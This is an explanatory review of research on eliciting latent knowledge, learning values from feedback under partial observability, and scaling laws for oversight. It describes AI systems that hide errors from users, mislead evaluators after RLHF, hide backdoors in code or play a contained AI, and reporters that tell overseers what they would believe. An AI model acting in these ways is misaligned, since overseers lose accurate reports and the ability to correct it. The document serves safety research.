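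Peter de Blanc's method for translating goals looks for the maps that best preserve each model's predictions. Christiano and colleagues believed it was open to the same kind of counterexample as the methods they tried themselves, but they didn't think the problem was hopeless. They imagined that aliens who were simulating our universe gave us the program. Science might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover its rules, but people who could run the program and watch themselves walk around in it might match its parts to everyday things in a few years. The right match could be obvious once somebody found it, but Christiano and colleagues had no general account of how people would recognize it.

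### Penalising the wrong reporter

If the two reporters give the same answers in training, developers might still tell them apart by how they work. The authors considered training the reporter to minimise

answering error + λ × penalty

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. Both reporters have the same answering error, so training should favour whichever has the smaller penalty.

Penalising complexity can favour the translator, which needs only a kind of dictionary between the AI's terms and ours, over the simulator, which has to contain a whole human model of the world. But the human model stays the same size as AI improves, while the dictionary may keep growing. One illustration uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell, while people see only rough totals and think in terms of a few objects, such as one that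 drifts diagonally. To find an object in the predictor's model, the translator must store its exact pattern of cells, so a pattern with twice as many cells takes about twice as much storage. The simulator has to store only how the object behaves, and that description grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the simulator is simpler, and the penalty selects the wrong reporter.

A penalty on computation time looks more promising. The simulator has to work through a person's reasoning afresh for every question, while the translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out. But if the predictor's net has ten trillion nodes, looking up an answer could take the translator a long time, while a person's reasoning about the training cases might be quick to imitate. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes this counterexample as leaving some room for hope, because a well-chosen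 set of hard cases might make imitation too slow.

Another proposal was to penalize the reporter for waiting until the predictor had worked out the final video, which the simulator needs and the translator doesn't. This fails if the robber tampers with the camera first and decides later whether to steal. Once the camera is showing a false picture, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the robber hasn't yet decided whether to take it. The reporter can reduce its penalty by answering "yes" at that point.

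Another approach is to look for inconsistencies across many cases. Suppose an innocent-looking action X, such as repeatedly reading one spot in memory, often corrupts the camera. The predictor correctly predicts that when X occurs, there is a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the vault really stops the robber, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People don't understand X and would put both chances at 1%.

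Whenever the diamond looks safe, the human simulator treats tampering and a safe diamond as equally likely explanations. Over all the cases with X, it reports each about 25% of the time, but hardly ever both together. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide in about 6% of cases. An overseer could recognise this pattern as the result of reasoning backwards from the video. The direct translator would report the true rates, without this pattern.

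Consistency checks would catch a simple human simulator, but a reporter could also learn to adjust its answers until they passed. Christiano and colleagues suspected that some way of doing this always exists. They also thought the computation it needs might depend mostly on the size of the human's model. If so, with a large enough predictor, it would still take less computation than translating the predictor's model into the human's. They described this argument as far from watertight.

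### How large does the gap have to be?

On this account, checking fails when the AI relies on knowledge that goes beyond the best model of the world people could come to understand, with AI assistance, on a competitive budget. The AI's general intelligence does not settle whether this is the case. If the AI doesn't rely on such knowledge, people can in principle produce labels that the simulator gets wrong. Otherwise, no label will separate the two reporters, and the result depends on which of them the training method happens to favour.

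A brilliant AI that thought in terms of rooms, cameras and thieves might therefore be fairly easy to oversee, while a much narrower system that only predicted how drugs affect cells could be past the limit in that subject. The limit can also move without any change in the AI, because better assistants would help people understand more, and cheaper training would shrink the budget for that work.

All this describes a worst case. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" shows that training could produce a human simulator, but not that this is likely, and it says that training on easy questions might well produce honest answers to hard ones. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists. The paper leaves open whether ontology identification makes up 50% of the remaining difficulty of eliciting latent knowledge or only 5%. It studies the worst case out of concern that a method that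 works on human-level AI might stop working soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another.

### Borderline cases

The argument also covers only clear-cut questions, which the authors call the "narrow" version of ELK. A counterexample counts only if the AI says something definitely false about a concrete matter. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake, "the diamond is in the room" is false. If somebody replaces its atoms one by one with new carbon atoms over many years, it is hard to say whether that statement is still true, and the authors set such cases aside. Similarly, if an AI assembles a strawberry from scratch, they don't expect it to settle whether the result is really a strawberry. They only want it not to claim that the strawberry came from a strawberry plant.

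They gave a reason to think narrow answers might be enough. If AI keeps us plainly alive, healthy and free to think, we can leave the hard questions to our wiser future selves. And if it becomes unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

This argument works well for survival but less well for honesty, harm and consent, because people meet borderline cases of these every day. For example, it is not obvious whether a true but misleading statement counts as honest. An AI could change how it treats such statements and still answer every clear-cut question about honesty correctly. Even a complete solution to narrow ELK would not reveal the change, and a reinterpretation seems most likely to start in the unclear cases.

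"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" acknowledges a related gap. Suppose a man watches a ten-second advertisement, which a brilliant marketer has chosen because it will lead him, five years later, to devote himself to making paperclips. He never notices anything he would call manipulation. He would get no warning from narrow ELK, because he has no idea how advertisements affect his values and can only treat the effect as chance. The paper suggests asking the AI how he would have turned out if he had seen other advertisements that seemed just as good to him. If only this one leads to paperclips, he has grounds to distrust the result, even if nobody can explain how the advertisement worked. The paper says this approach would need much more work.

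### What the contest found

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for proposed solutions. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, along with 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. To win, a proposal had to survive the counterexamples ARC had already listed, but it didn't have to solve the problem. ARC described further counterexamples to the main families of proposals.

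| Proposal | Why it might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that help a second AI with some task | True answers carry useful information | The reporter can hide a code for the second AI in details that people can't check |
| Require similar answers about similar situations | A simulator's answer flips suddenly once tampering is just too quick for the camera to catch | A tiny change inside the predictor, like adding "not" to a sentence, can stand for a big change in the world |
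| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it | This may discard what the reporter needs to work out people's beliefs | The most compact summary may itself describe what people would believe |

One prize-winning idea closely related to reinterpretation is to start with a simple predictor, for which direct translation may be the easiest way to answer, and then train a series of slightly better predictors, adjusting the reporter each time. If every step is small, updating an honest reporter should be easier than replacing it with a human simulator. Many machine learning researchers are optimistic because they similarly expect a system trained to be honest early on to stay honest as it improves.

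In the Alignment Research Center's counterexample, a predictor acquires a second model of the world, with no intermediate stages between the old model and the new one. The new model contributes little to the predictions at first, but translating it would immediately require a completely new set of translations. It may be simpler for the reporter to keep translating when the predictor uses the old model and to simulate a human when it uses the new one. A reporter that had always been honest would then change what it meant by "diamond" because the predictor's ontology had changed, and its past honesty would no longer be a guide to its answers.

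The Alignment Research Center later described a different open problem as central to its approach to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The problem is how to formalise the presumption that quantities are independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise.

### Experiments on elicitation

Experimenters have mostly worked on easier versions of the problem. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) focuses on whether someone has tampered with a set of measurements. The paper suggests, speculatively, that this may be notably easier than eliciting arbitrary knowledge, because real and faked successes may differ in structure when there are several measurements to compare.

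The most encouraging result came from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. They had language models label data without any human labels to learn from. Their algorithm starts with a few random labels and searches for a set that maximises

U = αP − I

P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. I counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both being marked correct, and α sets the balance between P and I. A high score suggests that the labels all express one concept that the model already has.

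Training on these labels worked as well as training on true labels in tests of mathematical correctness and truthfulness. Another test was to identify which of two blog posts a man had written. Human annotators got 60% right, while the model got 80%, matching a model trained on true labels. So the quality of human judgements does not always limit how well developers can get a model to perform.

The method fails when the model has no reason to pick out the concept that people want. Wen and colleagues showed this when they defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and the model did no better than chance. Labels can also be perfectly coherent and express the wrong concept. For example, "what a person would believe" is a coherent concept, and we can't tell from the score alone whether the model has found that or the truth.

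*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness in several methods, some using no labels and others using labels only for easy questions. In one test, the methods had to sort public statements that also differed in political leaning into true and false. Most sorted them by politics instead, because that difference was more prominent in the model. Other tests used training sets with few or no examples of the malicious code that the methods were meant to detect, or mixed mathematical problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges, and combining methods helped only in part.

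These tests used versions of Llama 3.1, which are far weaker than the best models of 2026, and the models had to answer without reasoning step by step. Better models may make fewer of these mistakes. But a more capable model also has more concepts that a method could pick out by accident. Canavan and colleagues could spot the errors only because they had the right answers.

These experiments need right answers, which limits what they can show about ontology mismatch. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained three models to conceal secrets (a keyword, an encoded instruction and the user's gender) and compared ways of extracting them. People can easily understand all of these secrets, so the experiment tests whether researchers can uncover hidden information, but not whether they can translate concepts that are foreign to them.

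Two proposals from 2026 go further but leave the same gap. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model on judgements of varying quality, so that developers can later ask it for the judgements an ideal evaluator would make. ARC had considered a similar idea during its contest. It objected that the model would learn how the judgements in its training data were produced, and might behave badly when asked to meet a standard that no real evaluator had met.

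*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes an AI that must state in ordinary language the hidden facts its predictions depend on. Training penalises the AI if the probabilities it gives to those statements are inconsistent. The paper acknowledges that this does not fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The design covers only knowledge that the AI can put into words, and where its concepts differ most from ours, there may be no words for what it knows.

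## When does feedback fix what a concept means?

An AI may be unable to put some of what it knows into words, but people can still rate what it does. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) found conditions under which these ratings can determine what people value, even when people misunderstand what they are rating. They interpret feedback using a model of what the evaluator believed when she gave it. For example, if a teacher gives an essay a low mark because she wrongly thinks the pupil copied it, the mark is evidence of how she feels about copying, not of how she feels about the essay.

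### Values as weighted sums

Lang and Forré start with a list of *features*, the aspects of an outcome that matter to the evaluator. In their model, this list is her ontology. Every outcome has each feature to some strength, and each feature has a weight that measures how much she cares about it. With two features, the true value of an outcome is

value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the strengths and w₁ and w₂ are the weights. The evaluator may be wrong about the strengths. If she believes they are b₁ and b₂, her feedback is

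feedback = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂

The weights are the same in both formulas, so a learner that knows what she believed can treat each piece of feedback as an equation and try to solve for the weights.

Suppose a customer rates closed lunch boxes by their labels. She gives 8 points to a box that she believes holds two sandwiches and a cake, and 5 points to one that she believes holds one sandwich and a cake. A sandwich must be worth 3 points to her, and a cake 2. The caterer can work out that a box of five sandwiches would be worth 15 points to her, although the customer has never rated one. This works even if the labels were wrong, as long as the caterer knows what the customer believed was in each box.

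If every box had seemed to hold as many cakes as sandwiches, the caterer would know only the combined value of one cake and one sandwich. That would still be enough for a caterer who always packs them in equal numbers. So whether feedback is sufficient depends on both what the system can do and what the evaluator believes.

Lang and Forré call whatever the feedback leaves open the *ambiguity*, and they prove that it equals

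Λ(ker E ∩ V)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- V is the set of weights that the learner considers possible.
- E turns weights into the feedback the evaluator would give for everything she might observe. Its kernel, ker E, contains every change to the weights that would leave all of that feedback the same.
- Λ turns weights into the true values of all the outcomes the system can reach.

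The ambiguity is the set of ways the true values could change under weight changes that no feedback could reveal and that the learner can't rule out in advance. If none of these weight changes alters the true values, the ambiguity is zero, and Lang and Forré call the belief model *complete*. This is certain to happen when the evaluator's beliefs span the true feature vectors, meaning that the strengths in any outcome the system can reach are a weighted combination of strengths that she sometimes believes are present. The box of five sandwiches meets this condition because it equals five times the difference between the two boxes she rated.

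### One new ability

The condition can fail for the AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The two features are "diamond present" and "camera shows diamond", each with a strength of 1 or 0. The owner trusts the camera, so she always believes that both are 1 or both are 0. Her feedback is w₁ + w₂ when the camera shows a diamond and 0 when it doesn't, so the learner can find out only the sum of the weights. The table compares three pairs of weights that sum to 1.

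| Outcome | What the owner believes | Her feedback | Value with weights (1, 0) | Value with weights (0, 1) | Value with weights (−100, 101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1): the diamond is safe and on camera | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0): the diamond is gone and the camera shows it | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1): the diamond is gone and the camera shows a fake picture | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 101 |

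The weights (1, 0) describe an owner who wants the diamond, and (0, 1) describe one who wants a picture of it. A weak system can reach only (1, 1) and (0, 0). Both pairs of weights value those outcomes at 1 and 0, and so do the weights (−100, 101). All three therefore fit the same feedback, and the system doesn't need to know which is right. A stronger system can also fake the picture and reach (0, 1), which the first owner values at 0 and the second at 1. A system that adopted the weights (−100, 101) would value it at 101, so it would much rather have the diamond stolen and the picture faked than have the diamond safe.

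In the notation above, ker E contains every change that adds some number *t* to the first weight and subtracts it from the second. This changes the value of (1, 1) by *t* − *t* = 0 and the value of (0, 1) by −*t*, which can be any number. The ambiguity is therefore zero for the weak system and unlimited for the stronger one. The owner would give the same feedback as before, and it is now insufficient only because the system has a new ability. Lang and Forré give a similar example, in which the evaluator fails to detect a vulnerability.

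A system could reinterpret its goal in the same way. If its weights moved from (1, 0) to (0, 1), "keep the diamond safe" would then mean "keep a diamond on the screen", and none of the owner's ratings would correct the change. Until the system learned to fake pictures, the change would not affect its behaviour either.

On this account, the detection limit does not fall at any particular size of capability gap. An evaluator's ontology might have a hundred features while her beliefs vary in only sixty independent ways, which would leave forty combinations of weights unsettled. These would be harmless as long as the system could produce only outcomes they didn't affect. A single new ability could make one of them matter, even if the system had barely improved overall.

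More information can also remove the ambiguity. If the learner knows in advance that the owner cares about the picture only as evidence, it can set w₂ to zero and work out w₁ from her feedback. This is the purpose of V in the formula. Alternatively, the owner might discover one fake afterwards and rate that case while believing (0, 1), which would reveal w₂. She wouldn't have to catch every later theft, because the learner could apply her weights to thefts she missed. But the learner would have to recognise those thefts itself. The model assumes it can, which means assuming that somebody has already found "diamond present" among the things the AI knows.

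### An assistant that hides its errors

Lang and Forré's result generalises an earlier one about *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a standard way to train AI models. In RLHF, people compare two examples of a system's behaviour, and developers train the system to do what people prefer. The usual theory assumes that people choose the better example more often when the difference in value is larger, according to

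chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(value of A − value of B)))

where β measures how reliably people choose the better one. If β is 1 and A is better by 2 points, they choose A about 88% of the time. Every difference in value has its own probability, so a learner with enough comparisons can work out all the differences. When evaluators see everything, this is enough to determine the best behaviour.

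Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied what happens when evaluators see only part of what a system does. An evaluator uses what she observes to form beliefs about everything that might have happened, then chooses the example with the higher expected value. If the learner ignores her beliefs and applies the usual formula, it learns how good the behaviour looks. They proved that when this leads a system away from the best behaviour, the system must make evaluators overestimate its behaviour more (deceptive inflation), sacrifice real value to keep them from underestimating it (overjustification), or both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

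One of their examples is an AI assistant that installs software while a user reads the log. The assistant can run a command in a way that hides error messages. If nothing about a program appears in the log, the user doesn't know whether the assistant skipped it or tried to install it and hid the failure. If she mostly assumes the assistant skipped it, the assistant learns in training to hide errors. In simulations, the assistant switched from hiding errors to installing the program openly at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

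Even a correct model of what the user believes doesn't let the learner identify the right goal here. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant used the command that hides errors, so the user's choices reveal only an average of how much she values those two outcomes. A goal that assigns enormous value to success with hidden errors fits that average just as well as the right goal does.

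Lang and colleagues tried the remedy in four small simulations, two with this installer and two with one that could produce needlessly long logs. The usual method never found the best behaviour, while a method that used the evaluator's beliefs found it in three of the four. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback in that simulation was still ambiguous under their theory. The evaluator was a program, and the learner had an exact model of its beliefs. The simulations show that the mathematics works in simple cases, but not that anyone could do the same with a real person.

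Real people don't have a probability for every complete sequence of events inside a computer. Lang and colleagues suggested it would be more practical to model people's beliefs about the features they care about, as the 2025 paper does.

### Misjudging what the evaluator believes

Even with a short list of features, the learner still has to know the evaluator's beliefs. How accurate must it be? Suppose the owner of the vault has become less trusting. She values the diamond at 1 and the picture at 0. A clear picture makes her 90% sure that the diamond is there, and a grainy one makes her 50% sure, so she gives scores of 0.9 and 0.5. The difference in her scores must come from the difference in her confidence:

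0.9 − 0.5 = (0.9 − 0.5) × w₁

The learner concludes that w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 0, and correctly assigns no value to a theft behind a fake picture. The variation in the owner's doubts was enough for the learner to work this out, even though she has never identified a theft.

The learner can afford a small mistake here. If it thinks that the grainy picture made her 53% sure, it values the theft at about −0.07 instead of 0. But suppose that the grainy picture really left her 88% sure, and the learner thinks she was 91% sure. The error is again three percentage points, but the calculation now gives

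w₁ = (0.9 − 0.88) / (0.9 − 0.91) = −2

and w₂ = 2.7. The learner values the theft at 2.7 and the real diamond on camera at only 0.7, so it concludes that the owner would prefer to be robbed.

Lang and colleagues proved a general result that fits both cases. If there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, but this guarantee weakens as the beliefs get closer to ones that would leave something ambiguous. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) traces how errors spread in a similar way when the learning system itself has to estimate a hidden state. Errors in its model of how the world changes lead to errors in its beliefs, and then in the values it infers.

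Beliefs are also hard to measure because they change. A human study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) found that people's beliefs about what an AI agent can do significantly affect which behaviour they prefer, and that simple interventions can change those beliefs. Developers can use such interventions to correct a false impression. But a belief model fitted to feedback on one system may be wrong for its more capable successor, because people will expect different things of it.

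The learner can't infer the beliefs from the same feedback, because a score of 0.9 could come from someone who values the diamond at 1 and is 90% sure it is there, or from someone who values it at 2 and is 45% sure. Lang and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Mindermann and Armstrong that, without further assumptions, a learner can't use a person's choices alone to work out both her values and how she makes decisions. Developers would need to get information some other way, such as by asking people what they think happened.

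### Values that don't add up

The model also assumes that values are weighted sums, but many values don't work that way. Consent, for example, requires a person to be both informed and free from pressure. Suppose an evaluator gives 1 point when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Each condition alone scores 0, so both weights must be 0. The weighted sum is then 0 even when both conditions hold, so no weights can represent her view.

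A designer could solve this by adding a third feature, "informed and free from pressure", with a weight of 1. With enough such features, a weighted sum can represent very complicated values, so the assumption is less restrictive than it looks. But the list has to include the right combinations, and the evaluator's beliefs have to vary enough to determine their weights. If she always assumes that an informed person is also under no pressure, her feedback will again fail to determine what the concept means.

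Features that nobody has thought of are harder to deal with. People used the word "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, long before chemists distinguished them in the nineteenth century. Suppose the owner of a vault in 1763 had asked a very advanced AI to guard a lump of jadeite. If the AI let somebody exchange it for nephrite, it could still truthfully answer "yes" when she asked, "Is the jade still there?" She might have lost something she would care about if she understood the exchange, but her ontology has no feature for the difference.

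If she later learns some chemistry, she has to replace her single weight for jade with two, one for each mineral. She couldn't tell the minerals apart when she gave her old ratings, so the AI can learn at most an average of the two new weights from them. The woman who gave up fish had the same problem with prawns, and this is where reinterpretation in the strict sense begins. Lang and Forré's theorem determines the weights within an ontology, not how to carry them into a new one.

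### Using the AI's own features

Lang and Forré introduce a condition they call *covering*, which is weaker than requiring the learner to copy the evaluator's features exactly. A model covers the true one if, for any weights the evaluator might have, the model has some weights that give every outcome the right value and predict her feedback correctly. Its features may be quite different from hers.

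If a covering model is also complete, the learner can use any of the model's weights that fit the feedback. Some of those weights must give the correct values because the model is covering, and all of them give the same values because it is complete, so they all give the correct values.

One way to get a covering model is to use an AI whose features *translate linearly* into the evaluator's, which means that each of her features is a weighted sum of the AI's. Suppose the AI represents the vault with three features: a real diamond on camera (r), a fake picture of one (f) and a real diamond that the camera can't see (h). The translation is

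diamond present = r + h

camera shows diamond = r + f

If the owner's weights are 1 for the diamond and 0 for the picture, the AI's weights should be 1 for r and h and 0 for f. The same translation has to work for both what she believes and what is true. The proof needs only that this translation exists, so nobody has to write it down. That is an advantage over methods that need an explicit dictionary between the two ontologies.

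But a list of features that covers what the owner values doesn't supply information missing from her feedback. If she trusts her camera, she believes either that a real diamond is on camera or that there is no diamond, so her ratings determine the weight of r but not the weights of f and h. A longer list is more likely to cover what she values, but the learner then has to determine more weights from the same feedback. A list that included everything a very capable AI can distinguish might cover her values perfectly and still leave most of the weights undetermined.

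Lang and Forré propose building covering models from *foundation models*, the large, broadly trained models behind products such as chatbots. The foundation model's internal features would have to represent both what actually happened and what the evaluator believed had happened. Representing the evaluator's beliefs is very close to what the human simulator does, but here it would help a learner identify where the evaluator went wrong.

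Nobody seems to have published a test of this proposal. Lang and Forré didn't test it themselves, but they call for experiments. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a related 2024 proposal, adjusts the usual formula for human comparisons to include what annotators know and how well they judge. That could help a learner discount poor feedback, but it doesn't test whether an AI's features cover a person's. For now, the theory is more useful for finding cases where feedback can't be enough than for showing that it is enough in a real system.

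### True under the wrong interpretation

The theory also takes the match between the AI's knowledge and the evaluator's features as given. A reporter that has to learn this match from a teacher's answers could learn a wrong one that still makes every answer true.

In the 1970s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam made a general argument of this kind, known as the *model-theoretic argument*. He imagined an ideal theory of the world, one that is consistent and passes every test people could give it. According to *Argument teoriomodelowy trzydzieści lat później*, a Polish review of the argument, he then used a theorem of logic to show that some abstract structure makes every sentence of the theory true. If the world has infinitely many parts, he could choose a structure with exactly as many objects as the world has parts, pair each object with a part, and use the pairs to decide what each word refers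 to. Under that interpretation, the whole theory is true of the world, even if "cat" no longer refers to cats. Putnam concluded that the truth of our sentences can't by itself fix what our words mean.

The same argument applies to eliciting latent knowledge. The teacher's answers take the place of the theory, the predictor's internal state takes the place of the world, and the reporter supplies the interpretation. Training rewards any interpretation that makes the answers true. Even if developers could rule out the human simulator and guarantee that the reporter always translated from the predictor, the reporter might still translate "diamond" as something else. In an extreme case, it could construct a new dictionary for every question, chosen to make the expected answer true.

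Some wrong interpretations would do no harm. Suppose a dictionary swaps "diamond" with "doorstop" and adjusts everything else to compensate, so that "in the room" applies to the doorstop exactly when the diamond is in the room. The owner who asks about her diamond will always get the right answer. She should worry about interpretations that match the teacher's answers in training but differ later. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gives a counterpart to plus and quus in *Putnam's Paradox*. People have classified only finitely many samples as water or not water, and an interpretation that matches those classifications can treat everything else in any way.

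More answers would eliminate many of these interpretations. Suppose a predictor has ten million internal features, each on or off at random in any given case. About ten of them would match 20 yes-or-no answers by chance. After 100 answers, almost certainly none would. A reporter that can combine features has many more candidates, so it would need more answers, but chance matches would still become rarer as answers accumulate.

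Interpretations that fit the teacher's answers for a reason are much harder to eliminate. If the teacher trusts the camera, a million more answers would not rule out "the camera shows a diamond". The practical danger comes mostly from a few plausible wrong interpretations like this one, which match the right one in every case as far as the teacher can tell, although Putnam's argument makes the problem look universal.

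Many philosophers reject Putnam's conclusion. David Lewis replied that some things are more natural candidates for the meaning of a word than others, so a sensible interpretation is better than a scrambled one even if both make the same sentences true. Others hold that a word refers to whatever has the right causal connection to people's use of it. Putnam answered that these replies only add more sentences to the theory, and that somebody could reinterpret those too. His critics object that a causal connection fixes a meaning by existing, whether or not anyone has described it. The critics seem to be right. AI developers can likewise do more than add to the list of answers a reporter must match. They can also change how it learns, but they would have to know which changes favour the right interpretation.

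A concept's history may be evidence of what it means. The name "Neptune" refers to a planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846 and other people learned it from them. Developers could similarly try to find out when a concept first appears in a network, while the network is still simple enough to understand, and follow the concept through the rest of training. They could also train the reporter on the judgements of researchers who study the network's internal workings, so that it learns from more than the teacher's view of the vault. The reporter would then learn those researchers' mistakes along with their skills. An abrupt change of ontology could also defeat this approach, as it could the step-by-step training proposed in ARC's contest.

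## How fast does detection fail as the gap grows?

Lang and Forré's theorem shows when an evaluator's feedback leaves a concept open, but it doesn't predict how often a real overseer would catch a system doing something wrong. Most of the evidence on that comes from research on *scalable oversight*, methods intended to let weaker overseers supervise more capable systems. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to relate an overseer's chance of success to the size of the capability gap by having weaker language models oversee stronger ones in four games.

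### Putting a number on the gap

They measured the gap in Elo ratings, which chess players use. An *Elo rating* is a score of playing strength in which the difference between two players predicts how often each wins. The overseer's chance of winning is

chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((system's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

The overseer wins half the time if the ratings are equal and 24% of the time if the system is 200 points ahead. A 400-point lead makes the exponent 1, so the overseer wins 1 time in 11, or 9.1%, and an 800-point lead leaves about 1%. Every extra 400 points multiplies the odds against the overseer by ten. Under this formula, detection becomes steadily rarer as the gap grows, without a sudden drop, and never reaches zero.

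For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. For each game they calculated two more ratings per model, one for how well it oversees and one for how well it gets past an overseer. They then modelled skill at a game as flat, then rising, then flat again as general ability *g* increases:

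- skill = a, if g is below g₁
- skill = a + α(g − g₁), if g is between g₁ and g₂
- skill = a + α(g₂ − g₁), if g is above g₂

α is the number of points of skill a model gains from each point of general ability. Below g₁, a player can't play at all. Above g₂, a player has nothing left to learn.

They tested this shape on a simple counting game. Two players take turns adding 1, 2, 3 or 4 to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then bringing the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21. The language models wrote programs to play the game, and their results roughly followed the three stages, levelling off once the models were good enough to find the winning strategy.

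The upper flat stretch helps some kinds of oversight. If a task is simple enough for the overseer to master completely, no capability gap is large enough to make detection fail. For example, a ten-year-old who plays noughts and crosses perfectly will never lose to a superintelligence. Judging whether a new drug does harm is presumably not simple enough to master completely.

### The four games

In every game, one side played the overseer and the other had instructions to beat it. The last column of the table gives estimates for *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. The chain spans 400 points of general ability in total, and Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best chance of success.

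| Game | What the overseer does | As general ability rises | Estimated success across 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Works with other players to find the one who is secretly against them | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judges which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Reviews a program for a hidden fault | Both sides improve, overseers more slowly | 10.0% |
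| Wargames | Tries to contain an AI in a role-played story | Overseers improve, the AI hardly does | 9.4% |

Debate looks far safer than the other games mostly because of how it works. A judge who tosses a coin picks the right debater half the time, whereas an overseer who acts at random in the other games almost never wins. A judge who knew the answer 3.4% of the time and guessed otherwise would also score 51.7%. It is more encouraging that stronger debaters didn't win more often, which suggests that a skilled judge could remain useful against very persuasive systems. But the results varied with the questions, and on one of the four question sets, stronger judges hardly did better either.

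Backdoor Code has the most worrying slopes, because general ability helped the model hiding the fault more than it helped the reviewer. But the stronger models did better mainly because more of their altered programs worked. Among working programs, reviewers caught the stronger models' faults about as often as the weaker models', so the hidden faults did not become harder to see, at least over the range of models tested.

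The experiments used models available in early 2025 with a fairly narrow range of general ratings, from 1103 to 1377, so the widest gap tested was 274 points. The success rates at 400 points come from extending straight lines beyond the data, which assumes that neither side's skill plateaus. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable than any in the study.

Another weakness of Chatbot Arena ratings as a measure of this gap is that they record which answers people prefer. If a model gained an ability that its human judges couldn't recognise, its rating might not rise at all. If people can measure a gap by comparing answers, they can still recognise some of what the stronger model does better.

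### Dividing the gap into steps

Developers hope that nested oversight will let them supervise systems far more capable than themselves, since each overseer would supervise only a near-peer. The Elo formula shows when this could help. Suppose that a point of general ability is worth one point of skill to both sides, and that the chain fails if any step fails. The overall chance of success is then the chance of success at one step raised to the power of the number of steps. The table compares an even task with one that gives the overseer a 400-point head start.

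| Number of steps | Gap at each step | Even task: each step | Even task: whole chain | Head start: each step | Head start: whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 24% | 5.8% | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 100 | 36% | 1.7% | 85% | 52% |
| 10 | 40 | 44% | 0.03% | 89% | 31% |

On the even task, dividing the gap into steps lowers the chance of success. The overseer is slightly behind at every step, however small, and wins less than half the time. Every step must succeed, so each one added to a long chain roughly halves the chance of overall success. With the head start, two steps are better than one. But even an overseer exactly as able as the system would win only 91% of the time, and the risk of failure accumulates, so the benefit is nearly gone by four steps.

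Nested oversight therefore needs tasks on which catching a fault is much easier than hiding one. Engels and colleagues reach the same conclusion and recommend designing oversight so that the overseer starts with an advantage and benefits more from extra ability. They also prove that a single step of oversight is best when the task strongly favours the system.

The multiplication assumes that the steps are independent, but in practice they may not be. A weakness shared by every model in a chain could defeat all the overseers at once. Developers would also have to keep succeeding. If they had to repeat the whole process regularly, each round had a 99% chance of success and any failure were permanent, they would have about an even chance of failing within 69 rounds.

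This calculation counts every step as a win or a loss, so it leaves out how small changes in a concept can add up. Suppose a carpenter makes twenty shelves, using each one as the pattern for the next. If each comes out half a millimetre longer than its pattern, he won't notice any difference between neighbours, but the last shelf will be about a centimetre longer than the first. A concept of harm could drift in the same way along a chain of AI overseers, even if each one correctly reports that its successor's concept is almost identical to its own. The carpenter can avoid the problem by measuring every shelf against the first, but the human at the start of the chain can't compare the last system's concept with her own, which is why she wanted the chain.

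### Training that makes mistakes harder to see

Human overseers can get worse at detection even if the system becomes no more capable. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small models that are now well out of date. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and earned more for judging correctly.

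Wen and colleagues then trained the models on imitations of human feedback. For the questions, they tried two rewards, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed two simple tests, because evaluators relied heavily on such tests. New evaluations gave the following results.

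| Task and reward | Judgements that were wrong, before → after | Wrong outputs people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

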